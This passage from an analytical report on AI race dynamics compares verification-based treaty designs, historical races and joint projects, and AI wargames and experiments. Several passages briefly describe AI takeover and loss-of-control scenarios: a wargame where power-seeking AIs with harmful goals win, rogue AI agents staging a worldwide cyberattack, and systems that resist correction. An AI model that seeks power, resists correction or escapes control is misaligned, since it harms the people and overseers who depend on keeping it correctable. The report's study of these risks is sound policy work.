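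Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten that time. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, they would make up for a 67-fold shortage of chips in under four years, at least for matching today's models. Total research transparency would also give a secret project every published improvement. The estimate therefore probably depends on algorithms improving more slowly, and Plan A does less to slow them than a research ban would.

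Inspection could also give away secrets. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a medium-sized run would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. The inspectors couldn't take any files, but they could remember a clever method. Power meters would reveal much less to a rival, but they would also be easier to fool. A country that declared every data centre would also be showing the other side where to strike. Scher and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a country has less reason to cheat if it expects to lose its data centres for doing so.

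Verification tools are at an early stage. IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technical verification, and calls that count optimistic. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two of the most practical efforts. Amodo is building a pilot system that reruns computations from one rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing has let a government-funded team try to defeat its methods and publish what it finds, including failures. Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one or two years, while Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for secure features inside chips.

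In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the tools for an international slowdown. IFP responded with a plan for government and industry to fund prototypes, share test hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others. The contest may be the most useful part, because neither government should trust a system that skilled opponents haven't tried to defeat.

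Better tools would also make more kinds of agreement possible. IFP warns that governments wanting a reliable deal today would probably have to carry out mass inspections or shut down data centres. A shutdown would turn "pacing" into a complete stop, which it is harder to persuade governments and companies to accept.

### Getting an agreement in time

Negotiating a deal could take longer than building AGI. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, because its members signed their first agreement two years after Congress authorised the system. They did so by keeping the group small and leaving the permanent terms for later. But according to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, so even two years might be too long. Scher and colleagues propose starting with small steps to build confidence, while Plan A starts with a crude emergency deal, as *Total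 research transparency would be nice* explains. An emergency deal would have to use methods that governments already trust, such as spies, satellites and inspectors. It could probably stop the largest training runs but not set a precise pace.

The two governments also have to agree on who keeps the lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would make the plan hard for Washington to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Astral Codex Ten replies that China is currently losing and would gain from an enforced tie, but this explains only why China might sign. The United States would have to decide that avoiding the danger was worth more than its lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader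 accepts a pause more readily than the laggard, but that leader still expects to win afterwards, which it could not expect under Plan A.

Even a signed deal might not itself ban dangerous training methods. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A mainly lets each country see the other's research, and that the two would have to negotiate each ban separately. The draft treaty, by contrast, would keep large training runs illegal unless both countries agreed otherwise, so a deadlock would leave the limit in place.

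### Theft and the danger of a sudden collapse

A joint laboratory would employ people from many countries, including rivals who might steal its work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest an isolated site, separate teams and strict background checks. Many states would join the ban on outside training, but only a few researchers would see the most sensitive results. China would have less reason to steal from a project whose benefits it shared, but its scientists could still go home knowing the laboratory's methods. The theft of a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model would be especially worrying, because the thief could use it to make the largest models much more powerful. The laboratory might therefore have to withhold safety research from its own members, which would make membership less attractive.

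The consortium's split encryption would protect the finished model but not the ideas used to build it. A thief would gain least under the draft treaty, because nobody would train more capable models. Under Plan A, algorithms would be published, so there would be no point in stealing them, but thieves would still want the trained models.

A halt could also end in a rush if either country left with all the chips it had accumulated and immediately trained a much larger model. Under the draft treaty, the council could limit chip production, and the declared sites would be easier to watch and disable. Destroying the chips would be safer, since a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI.

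Plan A predicts that any agreement will eventually fail, so it aims to finish the work within a decade or two. Some American arms treaties with Moscow lasted decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Total transparency would make an early collapse especially dangerous. While the agreement holds, shared research removes much of the reason to race, as in Gan's model. If the agreement failed, two nearly equal rivals would know each other's methods, and a small lead could decide the outcome. The safety research done before then would remain useful, so a collapse in the tenth year would do less harm than one in the second.

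### Leaving China out, or leaving nobody outside

MacAskill and Hadshar favour a small group of allies because it could negotiate quickly and share secrets more easily. They acknowledge that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. MacAskill's later design is meant to win China's support. Taiwan wouldn't be a founding member, and China could join later. Any country that stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty.

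China would have to give up its own frontier AI for a share in a consortium with an American majority. The promise of that share would be hard to enforce once the consortium had superintelligence. Offering a rival technology in exchange for not racing has the same weakness. If China refused to join, it would lose AI-related trade and perhaps its supply of foreign chips. A bloc that openly sought a monopoly on AGI and trained far larger models would probably alarm Beijing more than a merger of American companies would. The consortium might gain a longer lead than America could alone, but it could also give China a stronger reason to race or attack.

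A worldwide laboratory has the opposite problem, because no competitor could expose its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific approach. That would bring more ideas, but all the laboratories would answer to the same governors. Plan A keeps rival companies and lets outsiders examine their research, so it could preserve the scrutiny that competition provides while removing much of the hurry.

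### Which risks each design removes

| | Worldwide laboratory | Allied consortium | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of superintelligence | Later, with no set date | Probably sooner | Perhaps decades later | Around 2040 |
| Projects that could lose control | One | One, plus China's if it refuses | Only secret ones | Several, under one ceiling |
| Pressure to shorten tests | Low | High if China races | Low | Low until the deal breaks |
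| Outside scrutiny | Little | Some, from allies and China | Inspectors from both powers | Rival companies and both powers |

These entries assume that each design works as intended. The draft treaty would remove the most risk of loss of control, since it would stop developers from building the dangerous systems. It is also probably the hardest to sustain, because governments would have to give up the most for the longest time. Plan A requires less of them but allows AIs that could be dangerous. The allied consortium reduces competition only among countries that already cooperate, so it does the least about the two-nation race.

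Abuse of power remains possible in every design. Whoever governed a worldwide laboratory could control the only advanced AI, and the consortium would give most of that control to the United States. The draft treaty would require governments to track chips and watch researchers, powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could control superintelligence.

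The risk of war also depends on how members treat countries that refuse to join. Under the draft treaty, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could take stronger action to disrupt a forbidden project. If the United States and China both belong, they could probably stop a smaller country without a major war. If either leaves, the other members would have to threaten a nuclear power to enforce the limit.

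## Historical races and joint projects

Governments have raced for dangerous technologies and have sometimes built large projects together. A few selected cases can show that something is possible, such as a project hurrying on after its rival has given up, but not how often it happens. These cases are famous partly because they were dramatic, and they can't include the worst outcome, a race that killed everyone, because no one would be left to study it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, considers the bomb one of the most informative cases for later technologies, but warns against fitting expectations too closely to it.

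### The Manhattan Project and a rival that had stopped

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs in 1945, is the closest precedent for a single national project with a feared rival. Its early history shows that one poor manager can delay a whole national project. Lyman Briggs, who first ran the American effort, kept a British report on the bomb from his own scientists for five months, until a physicist from the British programme flew over to ask why nobody had replied. The government then committed itself fully, spending more than 100 times as much over the next three years as over the previous three. It also effectively merged its programme with Britain's, and Ord doubts that America would have had a bomb during the war otherwise.

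Forethought worried that a merged project would try fewer ideas, but the Manhattan Project pursued several at once because it had less time to spare than money. It tried several ways of enriching uranium and built two kinds of bomb, which were ready within three days of each other. However, it gave up too early on centrifuges, which small teams got working after the war.

Robert Furman, the Manhattan Project's intelligence chief, said that it "was built on fear", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany started its bomb research first. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America would have any. That same month, as the United States was speeding up its work, Germany decided against a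 full bomb programme. Its planners expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials elsewhere, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on races that rested on false beliefs.

The essay calls the atomic race a mistake that brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess about what Congress would have paid for in peacetime, so it deserves little weight. Ord thinks racing was reasonable, given what the Allies knew. Germany had the industry for a bomb and spent more on its V-2 rockets than America spent on the Manhattan Project. The decision to start was defensible, but the failure to reconsider it later is harder to defend.

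Ignorance also led the Americans to consider a second weapon. In 1943, some leading scientists feared that Germany would poison Allied food with radioactive material, and they began theoretical work on doing the same. They stopped when further analysis made the German threat look unlikely. Better information could have made the race worse, though. Ord thinks that if Germany had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, it would very likely have expanded its own programme.

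The Allies also sabotaged the German programme, which depended on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant because German scientists had ruled out graphite for reactors after a measurement error. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* describes repeated attacks on the plant by commandos, bombers and the Norwegian resistance. Sabotage can therefore slow a project that has one weak point. But the Allies still did not know how close Germany was to a bomb, so they could not relax even when the attacks succeeded.

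### Why the work went on

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't disregard the threat while any report remained unexplained. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found strong evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had never got beyond research. The last doubts ended in April 1945, when the mission captured most of the German uranium.

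The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, in December 1944 because the reason for his work no longer existed. No other scientist there did the same. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons he heard for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use the bomb. Groves had told him in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

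A government that starts a project as a race can therefore find new reasons to hurry after its rival has gone. The war with Japan was a real reason, so the work didn't continue on momentum alone. Still, this example counts against the hope that a government with a large lead would automatically slow down. Secrecy also made debate less likely, since the security chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

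### A calculation that nobody outside could check

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction spread around the world. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk this.

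A nuclear fire in the air would die out if, at every temperature the bomb could reach, the air lost energy faster than fusion produced it. Wartime calculations convinced the team that this would happen. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first test. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than was likely, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. But nobody had measured the reaction (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), so the team couldn't strictly rule out ignition. Measurements in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 paper had assumed.

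Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". He was right, but the process was poor. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people checking the calculation wanted the bomb for their own country. Ord suggests a second team could have repeated the work independently, while a "red team" looked for the best reasons not to go ahead.

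He also compares it with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of five megatons, but the bomb produced three times as much because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute nothing. The comparison isn't exact, since the Bravo designers were making a best guess, while the ignition team had assumed the worst. But worst-case assumptions cover only the reactions that somebody has thought of, and the Bravo designers had overlooked one.

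Groves ordered the first atomic test, Trinity, for 16 July 1945 so that President Truman would know whether he had a bomb when he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. Rain that night could have washed dangerous fallout onto nearby towns. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr 2021), the team waited 90 minutes for the storm to pass, but Groves refused to postpone the test to another day. Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier and Japan had no significant bomb programme, so this political deadline was not a response to a rival project.

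Two fatal accidents happened at Los Alamos after Japan had announced its surrender, while America was the only nuclear power. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin each accidentally set off a brief chain reaction in a plutonium core and received a lethal dose of radiation. Skilled people were still taking risks by hand even though no rival was close behind.

### The American-Soviet arms race

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The United States had expected the Soviet Union to need about ten, but at least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Rushing to test a weapon can also help rivals catch up. American hydrogen bomb tests reduced the next US lead by encouraging other countries to build their own and giving them essential information through the fallout, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

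Twice in the 1950s, the United States raced against Soviet forces that were much smaller than it believed. Intelligence estimates from 1954 to 1957 put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own. In 1956, the Soviet Union had about 30 of the feared M-4 bombers. Next came the missile gap, the false alarm over Soviet missiles that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. According to a CIA history (1975), the central problem in that dispute was a lack of information, which spies, intercepted signals and photographs resolved in late 1961.

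Learning that there was no missile gap didn't immediately calm the rivalry. An American official announced it publicly in October 1961, and nine days later the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever built. *Are you really in a race?* presents the test as a response to the speech, but it can't have been, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had already announced the test. The essay more plausibly suggests that the public humiliation made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more likely. President Kennedy later put the odds that the crisis would end in war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

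The weapons were dangerous even when nobody meant to use them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) lists 32 "Broken Arrows", or serious accidents with nuclear weapons, that the US Defense Department has reported since 1950. Many other close calls never made the official list, the writer Eric Schlosser explains in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*Interview with Eric Schlosser*, 2023). In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb failed, and only a low-voltage switch prevented an explosion, according to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*. The same kind of switch had failed in other incidents, the National Security Archive reports.

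Nuclear weapons accidents show how competition can make a technology less safe. A nuclear state wants a bomb that always explodes on command and never explodes otherwise, and Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, notes that these two requirements can conflict. A military that fears a surprise attack cares more that the bomb explodes on command. That fear also kept American bombers in the air with live weapons for much of the 1960s. The flights ended in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium.

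### Treaties between enemies

The two sides eventually agreed on limits. In 1963, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. In 1972, the two superpowers limited their long-range missiles and missile defences, relying on satellites to catch cheating. They didn't agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987, in a treaty under which they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

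Rivals who distrust each other can sign treaties and mostly keep them. The nuclear powers survived long enough to learn from their near-misses, but the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreement 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

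The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, had no inspections. The United States had already destroyed its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union assumed America would cheat and secretly ran the largest such programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. An agreement without verification can therefore leave one side racing alone and in secret, with no outsiders checking its safety.

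### The race to the Moon

In 1967, both sides in the space race lost crews within three months of each other. On 27 January, fire killed three American astronauts during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure, flammable materials and vulnerable wiring, and the crew couldn't open the inward-opening hatch in time. NASA's review board blamed these conditions and found that nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous.

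The board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire didn't name schedule pressure as a cause, but it reported that the spacecraft arrived with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished and needed another 623 after delivery. Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his staff after the fire that they had been too keen on the schedule. Despite the race, NASA then stopped crewed flights for 21 months, redesigned the hatch and removed much of the flammable material, and it still reached the Moon first.

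Soyuz 1 is a clearer case of haste. All three earlier attempts to fly the new Soviet spacecraft without a crew had failed in some way. Vladimir Komarov took off anyway on 23 April 1967, and died the next day when his main parachute didn't come out of its container. A second crew would have launched that day with the same kind of parachute if Komarov's ship hadn't already been in trouble. The Soviet inquiry concentrated on the parachute, and most of the evidence that political leaders pressed for the flight comes from engineers' memoirs and an official's diaries.

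The race contributed to the risks, but both programmes could recover because each accident killed only the people on board. The Soviet programme also paused for 18 months. Competition therefore didn't prevent a long pause after people had died, but it made one less likely beforehand, when the only evidence of danger was a list of faults.

### Disasters without a close rival

The *Challenger* disaster suggests that competition is not the main cause of recklessness, because it happened long after the race to the Moon. The space shuttle broke up on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised against launching in such cold weather because the rubber seals might fail, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had strained its staff and its supply of spare parts by trying to reach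 24 flights a year, after managing nine in 1985. NASA did compete with a European rocket for commercial satellites, but the main pressure came from its own promises to Congress and its customers.

Rivalry played even less of a part in the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. The Soviet state alone designed the reactor, ran it and supervised its safety. Soviet specialists had known for years that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but the operators didn't understand the danger. In 1992, an international advisory group shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and to a system that discouraged people from sharing bad news.

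These two cases refute the assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model that a lone team is perfectly careful. A team without a rival can still face deadlines, be ambitious and be tempted to ignore its engineers. But two disasters are too few to estimate how often monopolies fail, so they don't show that monopolies are as dangerous as races.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at a multilateral arrangement for a dangerous technology failed within a year. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr had wanted to make the Soviet Union a partner in the bomb project to avoid an arms race. He interested President Roosevelt, but Churchill blocked the idea. Ord thinks, in hindsight, that the idea had little downside, because Soviet spies were already obtaining the secrets.

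In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from the uranium mines onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy them first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. In December, the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent it was never put into effect.

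The United States meanwhile exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and the Soviet Union was secretly working on its own. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The United States would have kept its weapons during the transition, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would avoid this problem by applying the same limits to both countries from the start.

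Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about powerful technologies. According to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they found that radical proposals for international control can win broad support, but that this support may be tenuous and cynical. They also think secrecy may do harm. In 1946 the public and most politicians could know little about the weapons they were debating.

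The date of the bomb may have mattered too. *Are you really in a race?* asks whether controls would have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. Nobody can know, but the possibility is a reason to value delay even when it produces no extra safety research, because politics could change in the meantime, although it could change for the worse.

### CERN, ITER and Intelsat

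Joint projects have worked when the stakes were lower. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states and now has 25. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, cost more than four billion Swiss francs. CERN approved it in 1994 and started it in 2008, about three years late. Nine days later, an electrical fault damaged part of the collider, and repairs took 14 months. CERN then ran it at half its design energy for two years, even though an American laboratory was also looking for the Higgs boson. Losing that race would have meant only missing a discovery, so CERN risked little by being cautious.

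Critics of CERN's collider feared that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. In 2008, CERN published a safety assessment that ruled this out, partly because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Most of the people who wrote it worked for CERN, so it wasn't fully independent, but any physicist could check it, which was impossible with the ignition calculations in 1945.

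ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the best precedent for including rivals in a joint project. The idea came out of a 1985 summit between the American and Soviet leaders. The members, which are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, signed the agreement in 2006. They expected to spend about five billion euros and start the machine in 2016. The estimate has since passed 20 billion euros, and the start of research has slipped to 2034. Each member supplies parts from its own industry, so the parts arrive from several continents and don't always fit. When the French nuclear regulator held up assembly over safety concerns in 2022, no one could argue against the delay on the grounds that a rival was about to win.

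Intelsat, whose voting rules inspired MacAskill and Hadshar's consortium, was much faster. Eleven countries signed the first agreements in August 1964 and planned to spend about $200 million. The first satellite was in orbit by April 1965. Intelsat moved this quickly because the United States held most of the votes and American companies had already developed the technology. But the Soviet Union stayed out, and in 1971 it founded a competing organisation with its allies. This didn't matter much for telephone calls, but a second bloc training its own AGI would bring back the two-nation race.

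Slowness like ITER's would hurt a project that has to beat a rival, but it would help one that needs time for tests, as long as nobody else can go faster. ITER's agreement doesn't stop anyone from building fusion reactors elsewhere, and both China and private companies are building their own. If an AGI laboratory were as slow as ITER and outside work had no limit, it would fall behind, and its safety standards wouldn't apply to the most advanced systems. If a limit on outside work were enforced, an 18-year delay could be the laboratory's most useful feature because it would leave time for tests.

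These projects also depend on politics. The United States left ITER in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine, but ITER kept Russia as a member. Fusion is easier to share because it is still far from practical use.

### The cases compared

| Case | Rivals | Secrecy | Time pressure | Safety outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany, which had stopped | Very high | High | Ignition ruled out without outside review |
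| Nuclear arms race | Two superpowers | High | High | Dozens of accidents, near-misses, no nuclear war |
| Race to the Moon | Two superpowers | High on the Soviet side | High | Four deaths in 1967, then long pauses |
| *Challenger* | None close | Low | High | Seven deaths |
| Chernobyl | None | High | Moderate | Explosion and widespread contamination |
| CERN | Friendly | Low | Low | Damage in 2008, no deaths, 14-month repair |
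| ITER | None at first | Low | Low | Regulator could stop work |
| Intelsat | Soviet-led bloc from 1971 | Low | Moderate | Little danger to begin with |

Time pressure seems to matter more than the number of rivals, since NASA was under heavy pressure to launch *Challenger* despite having no close competitor. Secrecy made mistakes harder to catch both in the Manhattan Project, which had a rival, and at Chernobyl, which did not. The joint projects' good record is weak evidence that a multilateral AGI project would be safe, because satellites and particle colliders are much safer than hydrogen bombs, whoever builds them.

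### How far the comparison carries over to AI

According to AI Frontiers, the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, while private investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for Stargate, a group of AI data centres. In 1942, only a state could pay for the bomb, and there was almost nothing for it to take over. Today a government that wanted a single project would have to absorb or direct companies with their own owners, staff and customers. It could also regulate those companies, which wasn't possible with a foreign weapons programme. The United States and China aren't at war, which should make it easier to avoid rushing than it was for Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project.

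Unlike a half-finished bomb, AI models earn money at every stage of development, so a pause immediately costs companies revenue, and investors may press for the next model even without a foreign rival. *Challenger*, with its flight targets and paying customers, is therefore a better guide to some of the pressure than the Manhattan Project. Early sales also have a benefit, because millions of users find faults while the systems are still weak. The weapons designers had no similar chance to learn from early use. But users could miss a fault that appears only in a system able to resist correction.

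A stolen AI model could also be put to use faster than stolen bomb designs were. The Soviet Union had detailed American designs in 1945 and still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a bomb. Someone who stole a trained AI model could run it as soon as they had enough chips, so a single project's lead could vanish in days.

The biggest difference is how far a failure could spread. After losing a crew, NASA could find the cause and fly again, and even after Chernobyl, people elsewhere could redesign the same type of reactor. After losing control of a superintelligence, there might be no second attempt. The closest historical parallel is therefore the question of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but that was far easier to answer. Physicists could calculate how much energy the air would gain and lose, using assumptions that deliberately overstated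 the danger. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a superintelligence will stay under control, so a project would need more time and more outside review than the Manhattan Project had.

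## Strategy exercises, scenarios and surveys

No government has yet had to choose between testing a superintelligence and staying ahead of a rival, so researchers have asked people to simulate the choice. In some exercises, experts spend an afternoon playing governments and developers, while in others, strangers play a much simpler race. These exercises can show how people reason when a rival is close, which formal modellers have to assume. The organisers decide in advance how dangerous the AI would be, so the exercises can't be used to estimate that danger.

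### Games with several states and companies

In the board game Intelligence Rising, each team plays a government or a company trying to build advanced AI. A game typically has four teams, for example the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and it takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The game began in 2018 as a loose role-play and got firmer rules the next year.

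*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It describes races as destabilising and cooperation between countries as crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Weak cybersecurity or a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

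This is much weaker evidence than 43 experiments would be. Facilitators may remember the dramatic games best, and Gruetzemacher helped to create the game. The rules also reflect the designers' beliefs about AI. If the designers think hasty development is dangerous and write the rules accordingly, players who hurry will have more disasters, whether or not that would happen in reality. The players' willingness to negotiate is more informative, although trusting the wrong rival has no serious consequences in a game.

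The AI Futures Project runs a game in which one person plays the AIs, whose goals come from a random draw and may be harmful. Two of these games differed mainly in which government was cautious. In one, an unusually competent American government feared losing control and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other game, where China was the competent and cautious one. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't share its fears, and it couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its counterproposal. The American developers also missed the AI's desire for power, because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour.

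Two games described by one player are weak evidence. China also had little time, since its game began about nine months before superintelligence, and Daniel Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively. But the result fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is far ahead sees no reason to make concessions. If the result and the model both hold, a joint slowdown depends much more on whether the United States wants one than on whether China does.

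### American officials with nobody playing China

According to RAND, players in its "Day After AGI" exercises act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president, with no opposing team. Girven, a RAND researcher, reports 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours on them, which works out to about 13 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

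The scenario closest to a two-nation race is "Two Moonshots". American spies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of the exercise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

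The players all had the same intelligence reports, so they disagreed largely because they weighed losing the race against losing control differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that weighing determines whether two states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. The exercise suggests a real committee could also be split on it, in which case a president's choice of advisers might matter as much as any fact about China.

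Many of the players' practical suggestions would bring AGI sooner. They often called for more investment and looser energy rules, and discussed giving developers access to classified data. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures, which would leave less time to question decisions. However, the exercise can't show whether these measures would start or worsen a race, because nobody played a Chinese government that could respond.

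A race could also make an accident harder to handle. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. If two hostile governments were racing, either might mistake a loss of control for an attack by the other and retaliate when it needed the other's help. Many players also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for anyone to respond effectively.

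A single careful project can lose its influence over safety if someone else releases an equally capable model. This happened in three European exercises in July 2026, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals first exploited a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT. Then a competitor with the same abilities and few safeguards was released as open weights, and the officials lost the leverage they had over the first model. The organisers wrote this competitor into the scenario, so the exercises show how the danger could arise but not how likely it is.

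*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these published exercises, which had ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The organisers chose both the accident and the race, so this exercise, too, can't be used to judge whether races cause accidents.

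### A laboratory race between strangers

Laboratory experiments can count people's choices instead of relying on a facilitator's memory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players did not know when it would end.

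Only players who won or tied could have a setback. Their risk was the share of their choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% risk.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and Unsafe choices were common even in the 90% group.

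The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest version of their analysis, when a rival chose Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were multiplied by about 1.8. For a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65%. Players also tended to switch to Safe after their rival had chosen it. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model of rivals who respond to each other's speed, and suggests that a visible slowdown by one side might encourage the other to slow down too.

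The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of a lead disappeared or reversed slightly. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

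They also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk was low, the winning strategy was to always choose Unsafe. At a medium maximum risk, it was to start Unsafe and then respond to the rival, and at a high one, to start Safe and then respond to the rival. These strategies win when those with higher payoffs are much more likely to spread. But the model fitted the real players best when payoffs had only a weak influence and there was a lot of random behaviour, so it doesn't explain their choices very well.

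Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment can't show that this would work, because everyone had exactly one rival. A direct test would have some people play alone, some against one rival and some against several. The stakes also differed from those of AGI, because a reckless player endangered only their own winnings, while a reckless developer could endanger everyone, including careful rivals.

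### *AI 2027* as a worked story

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of a two-nation race. It runs month by month and has two endings. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises but chose the events itself. A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true exactly, even if every step is plausible. Ten independent steps that each have an 80% chance would all happen only about 11% of the time.

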